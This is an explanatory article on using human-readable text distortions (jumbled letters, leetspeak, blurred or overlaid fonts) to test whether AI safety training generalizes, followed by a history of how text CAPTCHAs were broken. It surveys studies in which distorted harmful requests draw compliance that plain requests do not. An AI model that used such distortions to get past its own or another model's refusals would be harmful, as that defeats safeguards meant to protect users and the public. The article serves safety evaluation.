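# Human-Readable Distortions as a Test of How AI Safety Training Generalizes

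## The CAPTCHA test and its reversal

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer generates and grades, and that people pass easily but computer programs fail. The familiar kind shows website visitors a word with bent or smeared letters and asks them to type it. AI safety research has taken up a reversed version, in which people and an AI model can both read a distorted message, but the distortion changes how the model responds. A model that declines a harmful request in ordinary spelling may answer the same request after someone alters a few characters. Evaluators can easily miss this change because they mostly test safe behavior with ordinary spelling.

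A harmless sentence is enough to show the distortions. The first two versions below come from *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006), a reading experiment.

- Plain text: The boy could not solve the problem so he asked for help.
- Jumbled letters: The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help.
- Look-alike characters: Th3 b0y c0uld n0t s0lv3 th3 pr0bl3m s0 h3 ask3d f0r h3lp.
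- Blurred image: a picture of the plain sentence in small print, out of focus, so that neighboring letters run together but the words still stand out.

For each version, researchers can test whether a person can read it, whether a model can read it, and whether the model responds to it as it does to the plain version.

People can read the jumbled version, but more slowly. Thirty students in the experiment read normal sentences at 255 words a minute and sentences with jumbled inner letters at 227. Jumbling the ends of words slowed them to 189, and jumbling the beginnings to 163. They answered comprehension questions accurately, though half of them reported not understanding a few words.

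Models can also handle jumbled letters. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) trained versions of the language model BERT on normal and on scrambled text and found that scrambling reduced performance less than expected. Sperduti's explanation is that few English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored, and that those that do, such as "form" and "from", tend to appear in quite different contexts. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, can be harder. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) sent harmful requests in leetspeak with added emoji to five small models, which misunderstood more than a third of the requests.

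The sentence about the boy and his problem contains nothing for a model to decline. How a model treats a distorted sentence matters only when the sentence asks for something harmful.

### What makes a test a CAPTCHA

According to a Rutgers University history of the test, in 1997 Andrei Broder's team at the search engine AltaVista made users retype distorted text that character-recognition software could not then read, to stop spam programs from submitting web addresses in bulk. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, defined the test formally. The test is a program V that interacts with a person or program A and then accepts or rejects it. A's success is the probability that V accepts A, taken over the random choices of both. People count as able to do the test if at least a share α of the population has success above β. The test must also be hard for machines, in the sense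 that anyone who wrote a program with success above η could use it to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard.

Neither part of the definition can be proved outright. Only trials with people can establish α and β, and people differ (a color-blind person may fail a test that depends on telling colors apart). Nor can anyone prove that no program will ever pass, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes. The definition therefore depends on the current state of AI, and distorted text no longer meets it. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes in passing that generative models broke text CAPTCHAs.

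Working systems set the success threshold for people far above the one for programs. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) describes a version that used words from scanned books. People succeeded 96.1% of the time over more than a billion responses. A program that succeeded even 5% of the time would have counted as breaking the test, because a program can try again.

The test must also run without a human examiner, so the computer has to produce each question together with its answer. Distorted text makes this easy. The program starts from an image i of a known word, applies a random transformation t, shows the result t(i), and keeps the word as the answer key. The 2003 definition also requires the code to be public, with only the random draws hidden. A test that took its paragraphs from a secret book would not qualify, since anyone who obtained the book could pass without any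 advance in AI. The reversed test also uses a known message, a transformation that people "can easily undo", and an answer key, and it adds a question about behavior.

### How a distorted message reaches a model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, rather than letter by letter. A common word such as "problem" is usually a single token, but "probelm" and "pr0bl3m" tend to break into several fragments that seldom occur together in ordinary text. A change that barely slows a human reader can therefore replace a familiar token with an unusual sequence of tokens.

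*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory language in Bangla, tested models on text with odd spacing inside it. The spacing broke up the usual tokens, and the models' comprehension fell by almost 13 percentage points, to 76%. Their unsafe output also appeared to fall, but only because the models were confused and produced nonsensical completions, an effect the study calls a "containment mirage".

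A vision-language model converts images into numerical representations and processes them alongside text tokens, so it has to read the blurred sentence from a picture. If it can't, it too may look safe only because it did not understand the request. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) describes 50 cases in which the model GPT-4o did not carry out a request shown in very small type. The model could not read the text in 35 of them and refused in only 10. After the researchers made the text more readable to the model, refusals rose to 28.

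Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and then give it safety training. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe the usual method as further training on human preferences and AI feedback, which teaches the model to refuse certain categories of request. A model can also respond safely without refusing, by explaining the danger or steering the user toward something harmless. Wei and colleagues suspected that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that safety training did not cover, a hypothesis they named mismatched generalization.

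### The reversed question

Let x be a request in plain text, T a distortion, and T(x) the request after distortion. The pair (x, T) is a counted case for a given model when all of the following hold:

1. People recover x from T(x).
2. The model recovers x from T(x).
3. The model handles x safely and does not handle T(x) safely.

Write H for the first condition and M for the second, each equal to 1 if it holds and 0 if not, and let S be 1 for safe handling and 0 for harmful compliance, meaning usable help with a harmful request. Then

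C(x, T) = H × M × S(x) × (1 − S(T(x))),

and a case counts only if C = 1. In an experiment every factor is really a rate with a cutoff. The CAPTCHA definition offers a model for H: state what share of readers must recover the message, and how accurately.

The factor S(x) excludes models that were unsafe to begin with. Mistral 7B, one of the models in Maddula's study, complied with 91% of the harmful requests in plain text, so its compliance with a distorted request isn't evidence that the distortion had any effect.

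Chance also has to be ruled out, because a model can respond differently to the same words on two occasions. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms each, including a paraphrase and a translation. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. To test whether repetition alone would have the same effect, they sent the original form five times to two of the models, with output randomness set to its minimum, and got no new unsafe responses. They also ran 250 harmless prompts, of which 6% to 18% drew a refusal only after rewording. A counted case on its own therefore shows that the model is unstable under the distortion, but only a comparison with harmless prompts can show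 whether the instability is particular to harmful requests.

The possible outcomes, for a model that handles the plain request safely, are these:

| People read T(x) | Model reads T(x) | Response to T(x) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Confusion, an answer to some other question, or a refusal without understanding | Comprehension failure. The classic text CAPTCHA belongs here |
| Yes | Yes | Safe | Safety behavior holds |
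| Yes | Yes | Harmful compliance | Counted case, the target of the reversed test |
| No | Yes | Safe or harmful | Outside the test: ciphers, invisible characters, puzzles that admit AI agents |
| No | No | Any | The message is lost |

Comprehension failure is easy to mistake for safety when M goes unmeasured. Leetspeak with emoji brought harmful compliance in Maddula's study down from 22.87% to 2.40%, which looks like a large improvement. But of the 343 plain requests that had drawn harmful compliance, 242 became comprehension failures and only 67 drew a safe response. In one reply Mistral 7B took "573p-by-573p", which is "step-by-step" with digits, for the dimensions of an image. (Maddula did not test whether people could read the prompts, so the study leaves H open.)

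### Why people must be able to read the message

Judged by the misuser's needs alone, the legibility condition is too strict, because a person who wants harmful help from a model needs only the model to understand the request. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe a category that covers such requests, the payload-constrained input, in which human perception may play no part. Their example is malware, which has to keep working but can look like anything. They distinguish this from changes that must preserve content for a human audience, such as cropping or re-filming a pirated boxing match, where viewers tolerate obvious alterations as long as they can follow the fight.

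The human-readability requirement is there to make the measurement valid. If a distortion changes what a message means, a change in the model's behavior may be a good response to a different request. Someone therefore has to check that T(x) still says x. The model under test is unreliable for this check because its reading is part of what is being tested. A second model is better, and Zhou and colleagues used one to check that rewording had preserved intent, but two models may share a misreading. Human readers provide a standard that does not depend on any model.

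Researchers have often assumed that their alterations preserved meaning, but readers have not always agreed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people reviews in which nine published methods had replaced words to fool a classifier. Readers judged 28.14% of the altered reviews to have the opposite sentiment from their original label. They also disagreed with the label on about 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the difference of about 17 points is a better estimate of how often the alterations changed the meaning. With two of the methods, readers matched the original label only 55.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while four others caused no significant loss of agreement. Swapping characters may well change meaning less than replacing words does, but these results are reason enough to check.

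Counting altered characters is a poor way to judge whether people can still read a word. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg et al., 2023) describes legibility as a necessary condition that earlier work had enforced loosely, by intuition. The researchers collected about 30,000 judgments on words spelled with look-alike characters. A simple statistical model that used only the number of changed letters and how far each replacement was from the original matched the researchers' own assessments 56.7% of the time. People agreed with one another much more often, with at least two of three annotators choosing the same one of four possible answers on 92.7% of the test pairs.

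Legibility depends on the message as well as the rule. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge jumbled its own name by the usual rule, which keeps each word's first and last letters fixed, and got "the Citonogin and Brian Scenecis Uint". Most people will find this much harder to read than the sentence about the boy. The definition therefore counts pairs (x, T) instead of declaring a distortion legible for every message.

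Requiring that people can read the distorted text also keeps the test close to what people write. Seth and colleagues point to Twitter users who respell words to get past the platform's filters while their followers can still read them. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database of altered spellings that people have used online, defines a text perturbation without requiring that any model fail on it. The same approach suits the reversed test, because the experimenter chooses distortions for their legibility to people, not for the damage they do to one model. The test does not count misuse through encodings that only a model can read, so a low rate of counted cases does not show that misuse in general is rare.

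### Invisible changes, ciphers and other reverse CAPTCHAs

These distortions differ from the better-known adversarial examples in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest pixel changes that would alter a network's answer, and found changes that people could hardly see. In one set of photographs, the network labeled every altered image an ostrich. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the typical pair as two pictures that seem identical to the human eye. Szegedy and colleagues also tried the opposite, covering handwritten digits with random noise until people could barely read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Human and machine perception can therefore differ in either direction. A barely visible pixel change makes the network misidentify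 its input, whereas a counted case requires the model to get the message right and then respond to it differently. The distortion is also usually visible, and swapping two letters doesn't require access to a model's internals.

Ciphers and encodings fail the legibility condition. In Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, the word "help" becomes "aGVscA==". Some models decode this easily, but very few people can. Text in invisible characters is an even clearer failure. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models would follow instructions written in Unicode characters that a screen does not display. Leetspeak is closer to a borderline case because practiced readers can read it and others may not be able to, so the result depends on whom the experimenter recruits.

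The name "reverse CAPTCHA" already has other uses, as Graves's title shows. Xu and colleagues use it for a gate that admits AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and keeps people out. Their version sets a time limit that software can meet but people read too slowly to meet. Secilmis, in *Prove You Are a Robot*, describes a cruder version that the company Browser Use tried for sign-ups and had retired by August 2026. It presented an arithmetic puzzle about two trains and a bird, written with random capitals, stray symbols and number words from another language. The company expected an agent to parse it at once and a person to give up.

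## How text CAPTCHAs were broken

According to von Ahn and colleagues, AltaVista's 1997 puzzle only had to defeat character-recognition software that anyone could buy. By the end of 2013, a program at Google could read Google's hardest distorted words almost without error.

### The either-way argument

Websites wanted such a test to block automated votes and sign-ups. When a news site ran a poll in 1999 on the best graduate school in computer science, students at MIT and Carnegie Mellon wrote programs that cast more than 21,000 votes for each of their schools, while every other school got fewer than 1,000. At Yahoo, programs signed up for thousands of email accounts a minute.

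Von Ahn and colleagues argued in 2003 that a CAPTCHA is useful even if it is broken. It lets websites tell people from programs until someone writes a program that passes, and that program solves a hard problem in AI. The idea came from cryptography, where a code's security can depend on the assumption that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. A fast way to factor would be useful mainly for breaking codes, whereas a program that reads distorted text would have other uses. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. They thought such progress might harm CAPTCHAs less than codes, because a visitor has to answer within a short time and a program written next year cannot undo the protection a site had today.

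The second half of the argument depends on a proof that any program that passes the test can be used to solve the stated problem. Without that proof, an attacker may pass by exploiting a quirk of the puzzle, without making progress on that problem. Von Ahn and colleagues gave such proofs for two abstract families of tests, but conceded that nobody had one for the test Yahoo was then using.

EZ-Gimpy showed a single distorted English word on a cluttered background. Gimpy, a harder version, overlaid ten words in pairs and required users to identify any three. Mori and Malik attacked both in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*. Their first program recorded roughly where the edges lay around selected points in the image, compared these patterns with stored patterns for the 26 letters, and combined neighboring candidate letters into words from the test's dictionary. It read 158 of 191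 EZ-Gimpy images (83%). Their second program compared whole words, because heavy clutter can make a single letter unreadable even when the word is clear. It read 176 of the 191 (92%).

The second program found three correct words in 33% of Gimpy images. The sample was only 24 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 53%, but a CAPTCHA that programs pass even 18% of the time would be useless for keeping them out.

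It is less clear whether this solved a hard AI problem. *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, by Mori and Malik, reports that the attack used general-purpose methods, and that the same ideas had been used to find people in images and recognize three-dimensional objects, which supports the either-way argument. However, the programs chose words from known dictionaries of 561 words for EZ-Gimpy and 411 for Gimpy, which is a narrower problem than reading. *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs*, by Baird and Luk, reports that Mori and Malik's attack could not break BaffleText, a test Baird helped design that used pronounceable strings outside the English dictionary.

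### Finding the characters and naming them

Reading a distorted word letter by letter involves two tasks, segmentation and recognition. Segmentation means locating the characters in the right order, and recognition means identifying each located character. Clutter such as crossing lines mostly makes segmentation harder, while bending and rotating the letters mostly makes recognition harder.

In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard of Microsoft Research measured separately how well programs could find the characters in a CAPTCHA and how well they could name them. "Human interaction proof" is an older name for a CAPTCHA. The researchers labeled 2,500 puzzles by hand for each scheme they attacked. They wrote short routines for each website to find the characters, which was often easy. EZ-Gimpy, for example, drew all its letters in black,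 whatever the background color. To name the characters, they trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to detect small visual patterns wherever they occur in an image. *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, by Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), gives the results more fully.

If a program segments a puzzle correctly with probability s, and then names each of its n characters correctly with probability r, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is

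P = s × rⁿ.

For Mailblocks, an email service with seven-character puzzles, the formula gives 0.888 × 0.959⁷ = 66.2%. For Google, whose puzzles average 6.5 characters, it gives 0.102 × 0.893^6.5 = 4.9%. The formula assumes that a mistake on one character does not make a mistake on the next more likely. The researchers measured s and r, then used the formula to calculate the whole-puzzle rates. The fourth column below shows rⁿ, the success rate a program would have if segmentation never failed.

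| Scheme | Segmentation (s) | Recognition per character (r) | All characters, given segmentation (rⁿ) | Whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 74.6% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 50.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 78.2% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 61.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 29.7% | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 47.9% | 4.9% |

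Google's puzzle was strong because its letters touched and followed a curved line, so the program could seldom separate them. Perfect recognition of individual letters would have raised the program's success rate only from 4.9% to 10.2%, while perfect segmentation (separating the letters) would have raised it to 47.9%. Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that a puzzle's security depends on segmentation and that recognition "appears to be a solved problem".

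The first claim holds for the two strongest schemes and both of Yahoo's, but not for Mailblocks or Register.com. The researchers wrote that most errors on Mailblocks came from segmentation. But by their own rates, segmentation caused failures on 11% of the puzzles and recognition on a further 23%, because even a 4% error rate per character adds up over seven characters. On Register.com, almost all the failures came from recognition.

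Yahoo's second version shows how hard it was to strengthen a puzzle by guesswork. In August 2004 the company replaced dictionary words with random letters and digits, crossed by lines and arcs. This stopped attacks that relied on a dictionary, but the Microsoft program didn't use one, and it did better on the new puzzle than on the old.

### The target and the sweet spot

Chellapilla and colleagues wanted people to succeed about 90% of the time and programs less than once in 10,000 tries. Chellapilla and Simard had asked for only 80% from people a year earlier. The limit for programs was meant to make automated attacks more expensive than hiring people. If one automated try costs a ten-thousandth of what a person charges to solve a puzzle, a program must succeed at least once in 10,000 tries to be as cheap as the person.

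This standard is 500 times stricter than the 5% success rate that reCAPTCHA's makers later counted as breaking a test. The Microsoft program solved just under 5% of Ticketmaster's and Google's puzzles, so they met the looser standard but missed the stricter one by a factor of almost 500. EZ-Gimpy failed the stricter standard even against a program that guessed at random from its list of 561 words, without reading the image. When a test is broken by guessing, websites are left unprotected and AI researchers learn nothing from it. The either-way argument rules out that outcome only for tests backed by a proof.

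Even a CAPTCHA that no program could solve would not have made spam unprofitable by itself. Chellapilla and colleagues cite an estimate that a puzzle at sign-up added at most 0.002 cents to the cost of each spam message, while sending the message cost or earned a spammer at least 0.0025 cents. Many spammers charged or earned five to ten times that.

A text CAPTCHA has to be easy enough for people and hard enough for programs, a range that Chellapilla and colleagues called the "sweet spot". They warned that this range might not exist. If it did, they expected it to shrink, since computers and attackers would improve while people were unlikely to get better at reading distorted letters.

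Von Ahn and colleagues had a method that could in principle widen the gap between people's and programs' success rates when it was too small. A site can give each visitor m puzzles and accept those who solve more than k. As long as people do better than programs on a single puzzle, the designer can choose m and k to bring people's success rate as close to 1, and programs' as close to 0, as they like. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², where β and η are the success rates of people and programs on one puzzle.

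Chellapilla and colleagues thought a CAPTCHA might be inadequate if people solved it 90% of the time and programs 1%. If each puzzle were an independent trial, a site that set four puzzles and required three correct answers would admit about 95% of people and about four program attempts in a million. But each visitor would have to attempt four puzzles to open one email account. The method also fails completely if programs become better than people, because repetition then admits the programs and shuts the people out.

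### People against a network on single characters

The Microsoft researchers soon found that programs recognized characters better than people did. Their first tests had asked volunteers to read strings of eight characters, which also requires segmentation, while the network only had to name single characters. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues made the comparison fairer in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*. They showed 44 employees of a large software company single characters, each in its own box, and gave the network characters with the same kinds of distortion.

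The experiment covered seven distortions. Global warp stretched a whole letter out of shape, and local warp rippled its strokes. Three others added arcs in the color of the letters, either thin, thick, or thick but never crossing a letter. The last two added thin or thick arcs in the background color, which cut letters into pieces. For each distortion, the researchers trained the network on 90,000 characters and tested it on 10,000 others.

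The network did as well as people or better on all seven. The widest gap that the researchers describe was on local warp. People read almost everything up to level 40 but did poorly from level 60 upward, while the network stayed above 99.5% up to level 60 and still named more than 96% of characters at level 80. The two did almost equally well on global warp, both staying above 85% throughout. Both did poorly when thick arcs crossed the letters, and people did worse than the network. At high densities, the arcs covered so much of a letter that little was left to recognize.

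The network had been trained on tens of thousands of examples of the exact distortion in the test, always in Times, and could do nothing else, while the volunteers relied on their ordinary reading ability. The experiment therefore shows that a specialized program could beat people at the one task a website set, which is all an attacker needs. Whether computers of the time read better than people in general is a separate question that the experiment doesn't settle.

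Chellapilla and colleagues responded by shifting the difficulty from recognizing characters to segmenting them. They scattered arcs that looked like parts of letters among the real characters so that a recognizer would detect false characters. If it detects eight false characters and eight real ones, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the sixteen. With 24 false characters, there are more than ten million. Microsoft used a similar design to protect Hotmail registration.

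In a trial with 38 people, Chellapilla and colleagues reported per-character accuracy above 91% on one version of this puzzle and above 89% on a more cluttered one, and called people "surprisingly good" at it. Each puzzle had eight characters, so if errors were independent, 91% accuracy per character would mean that people solved only about 47% of whole puzzles, far below the 90% target. Errors were probably concentrated in a few difficult puzzles, which would make the true rate higher, but the researchers did not report a rate for whole puzzles.

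### One network for the whole word

Designers who relied on segmentation being hard assumed that a program had to find the characters before it could identify them. By 2008, attackers could already segment Microsoft's and Yahoo's puzzles. Later programs dropped the separate segmentation step. Bursztein's *The End is Nigh* contrasts the old approach, "segment then recognize", with a single machine-learning step, and applies the new approach to puzzles from Baidu, eBay, Wikipedia, Yahoo and others.

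Google's version came from a project to read house numbers in street photographs for its maps. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained one network that takes in the whole image and gives probabilities for the length of the number and for the digit in each position. For an image X, the probability of a sequence s₁ … sₙ is

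P(s₁ … sₙ | X) = P(length = n | X) × P(s₁ | X) × … × P(sₙ | X).

The product resembles the Microsoft formula, with the probability of the right length in place of the segmentation rate, but no part of the program cuts out characters. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of the house number 175, in which the edge of a door looks a little like a fourth digit. In their simplified figures, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a length of three and 0.9 to each of the three correct digits, so "175" scores 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Reading the door as another 1 gives "1751", which scores about 0.01. Comparing these scores in effect determines where the number ends as well as which digits it contains. The researchers suspected that the network's early layers located and separated the digits and its later layers identified them.

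Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a similar network on millions of reCAPTCHA images from the hardest category. It correctly transcribed 99.8% of a test set of 100,000. It read one word at a time, cropped from the two that reCAPTCHA showed, and could handle at most eight characters. Google ran reCAPTCHA, and few attackers could have collected so many examples. Goodfellow and colleagues added that reCAPTCHA as a whole was no weaker, because it already relied on other signs that a visitor was a person.

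Writers often compare this 99.8% with a human score of 33%. *Are we human?* (swyx, 2017) does so in notes on a talk by reCAPTCHA's lead engineer. The human score is much less well documented. It comes from a 2016 talk by Liu, a Google engineer, titled *reCaptcha Fights Spam And Sparked The Burger vs. Sandwich Debate*. Liu said that Google had tried the hardest text on "known humans" and that only one-third of them could recognize it, but did not say how many people took part or what counted as success. The 2013 paper gives no human result for CAPTCHAs, and the 98% human accuracy it mentions is for house numbers. Most visitors never saw the hardest text. Google gave easier distortions to those it already took for people, and 89% of their answers were right.

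How the puzzle became so hard matters more than the exact human rate. Liu explained that Google kept strengthening the distortion as character-recognition software improved. By the end, Google's own network could read the hardest text, which many people could not. For that text, there was no longer a level of distortion that people could read and software could not, as Chellapilla and colleagues had feared might happen, and setting more puzzles could not fix this.

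This result also fits the either-way argument better than any earlier break did. The same design that read the CAPTCHAs had helped Google extract close to 100 million house numbers, so the problem behind distorted text was useful and had been solved. Von Ahn and colleagues had also hoped that CAPTCHAs would motivate such advances, but the cost of making maps motivated this one. Goodfellow and colleagues later tested their method on CAPTCHAs to see how widely it applied.

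### After distorted text

In December 2014 Google announced a replacement for distorted-text CAPTCHAs. Shet (2014) wrote in *Are you a robot?* that distorted text on its own was "no longer a dependable test". Visitors would instead tick a box, and software would judge from their behavior whether they were people. Only doubtful cases would get a puzzle, such as picking out photographs of cats. According to swyx, Google planned to end the two-word version on March 31, 2018. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* describes distorted text as still common on websites.

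Von Ahn and colleagues had required the code of a CAPTCHA to be public, but sites that judge behavior instead keep their rules secret. Searles and Tsudik (2023), in *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"*, call the name a misnomer partly for this reason. The argument that a CAPTCHA is useful whether or not it is broken no longer applies, because a program can get through by imitating a person's clicks without solving any stated problem in AI. Searles and Tsudik also describe businesses that pay people very little to solve puzzles for programs as they come up, which defeats the test without advancing AI.

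Meanwhile, in 2017, the AI company Vicarious published a model that could break text puzzles with far less training data than its rivals needed. The model was partly inspired by the mammalian visual cortex, and it handled small changes in letter spacing better than its rivals did. Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular 'I Am Not a Robot' Tests* (2017) reports that it solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA's text puzzles, against 87.4% for people, and more than half of those in several other schemes. The gap between the model and people made no difference to websites, because a program that succeeds two times in three has broken the test by either standard.

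In the widest comparison of people with programs, Searles and Tsudik had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs in the form websites used at the time. They tested only the people and took the figures for programs from earlier publications. The program figure for distorted text, 99.8%, is the one Google had reported ten years before on different puzzles.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
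|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% (agreement) | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA, images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The human figure for distorted text measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the researchers had no answer key for puzzles that belonged to other companies. They gave each puzzle to three people and measured how often at least two agreed. Agreement rose by 20% on average when they ignored capitalization, so part of the apparent failure came from how people typed the letters, not from trouble reading them. Searles and Tsudik conclude that programs can beat people on every type of CAPTCHA. Their accuracy data support this for the four types above, though only narrowly for reCAPTCHA's images. For two others, Geetest and Arkose,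 they lacked accuracy figures for people, programs or both.

In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich used YOLOv8, an object-recognition model, on the image puzzles of reCAPTCHA's second version, which ask visitors to pick out things such as traffic lights. United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* gives its success rate as 100%. The result adds nothing about distorted text, but it defeated the type of puzzle that Google had adopted to replace text. The researchers' paper, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), describes a good CAPTCHA as marking the boundary between "the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent human". A site has to admit everyone above a certain age, whatever their language or culture, so a puzzle can be too hard for some visitors long before programs overtake the average person.

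## What people can read and current models cannot

A reversed test counts only messages that the model can read, so anyone building one needs to know which distortions people can read but models still cannot. Ordinary distorted words no longer stop models, since Google's program could read the hardest ones in 2013. The clearest example in late 2026 of a distortion that does is a picture with two texts drawn on top of each other. Models also still fail some CAPTCHA puzzles that involve more than reading, such as clicking an exact spot or following something that moves.

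### Two texts in the same picture

Decoy Font, a typeface that Eric Lu published in 2026, puts two letters in every position, one as a thin, sharp outline and the other as soft shading that spreads beyond the outline. One sample has "SORRY ROBOT" in outline and "HAPPY HUMAN" in shading. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces DecoyBench, a set of 300 such pictures made with the font. The two texts in each picture have the same number of words and characters, with just under four words on average. Each picture comes in two sizes, 512 × 512 and 64 × 64 pixels.

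The researchers split the set into five parts and gave each part to two people, ten in all, who typed whatever texts they could make out. These readers had no time limit and could sit at any distance from the screen. Six vision-language models transcribed the same pictures: GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. The researchers tested each model with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they asked for all the text in the image. In the detailed prompt, they explained that two texts overlapped and told the model to ignore the outlines and read the shading as if the picture were blurred. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the whole text, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces.

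| Picture size | Text | People | Six models, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | Sharp outline | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 | Soft shading | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 | Sharp outline | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 | Soft shading | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

People read both texts correctly in 96.0% of the full-size pictures. With the plain prompt, no model read the shaded text in any of them. The best result with the detailed prompt was GPT-5.6 Luna's 1.0%, or three pictures out of 300.

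The detailed prompt often led models to invent a second text. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned an average of 1.09 texts per picture with the plain prompt and 1.99 with the detailed one, but it never got the shaded text right. Most of the invented texts were unrelated to the real one. In some answers, models got a few of the shaded letters right and filled in the rest with likely ones, so they were detecting a little of the shading. An evaluator who checked only whether the model had produced a second text would have thought it could read both.

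### Why shrinking the picture helps

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across a picture. Thin lines and sharp edges have high spatial frequency, and gradual shading has low spatial frequency. A picture N pixels wide can show at most N/2 alternations between light and dark across its width, because each alternation needs one light pixel and one dark one. Shrinking a picture from 512 pixels wide to 64 lowers that limit from 256 alternations to 32. Each pixel in the small picture replaces a block of 8 × 8 pixels, so a thin outline fades into its surroundings, while gradual shading survives because it changes over longer distances.

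People can get a similar effect by squinting or stepping back. İncidelen and colleagues cite 2006 research on hybrid images, which combine the coarse detail of one picture with the fine detail of another. Viewers see one picture up close and the other from a distance.

The models can recognize the shaded letters at small size, and the full-size picture contains enough information to read them, since the researchers made the small picture from it. The difficulty must therefore lie in how the models process the larger version. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that models prioritize sharp outlines when a picture contains both outlines and shading. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because they never showed the shading at full size without the outlines. The models might find such large, soft letters hard to read even on their own.

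The human results also have limits. Ten readers is a small sample, and only two of them saw each picture. The readers saw pictures at both sizes in an unreported order, so some may have learned the shaded words from the small version first. All the pictures used English text in one style of one font. The study left out the three companies' largest models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Even so, a gap of 95 percentage points is far too wide for the sample size alone to explain.

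In a reversed test, a full-size DecoyBench picture could produce only a comprehension failure, while the same picture at 64 × 64 pixels would be a valid item. Evaluators therefore have to check whether the model understands the exact image they send. An agent with image-editing tools might easily make the full-size picture readable by shrinking it, although İncidelen and colleagues did not test this.

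### Which puzzles have fallen

CAPTCHAs allow a wider comparison, and three recent benchmarks cover different generations of models.

*CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) collected 61,464 puzzles of 25 kinds from 31 vendors. It tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had people solve the same kinds of puzzle. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 378 stored puzzles of 18 kinds, and GPT-5 did best. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that newer models could solve several existing puzzles, then introduced 27 new kinds and tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, as agents operating a real web browser.

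| Puzzle | People | Model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick matching photographs from a 3 × 3 grid | 93.6% | 97.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Zhang and Zhou |
| Type distorted words | 99.8% | 95.3% (GPT-4o) | Zhang and Zhou |
| Select the named animal | not tested | 100% (GPT-5.2) | Liu and colleagues |
| Click the largest region | 98.5% | 15.8% (Doubao 1.5) | Zhang and Zhou |
| Put a dot at the end of a path | not tested | 15% (GPT-5) | Wang and colleagues |
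| Click icons in a given order | not tested | 10% (GPT-5) | Wang and colleagues |
| Add up the dice | not tested | 0% (GPT-5) | Wang and colleagues |
| Assemble a jigsaw | 100% | 60% (Claude Opus 4.5, 3 of 5) | Liu and colleagues |
| Spot objects that change while hidden | 100% | 0% (all six) | Liu and colleagues |
| Type text visible only in motion | 100% | 0% (all six) | Liu and colleagues |

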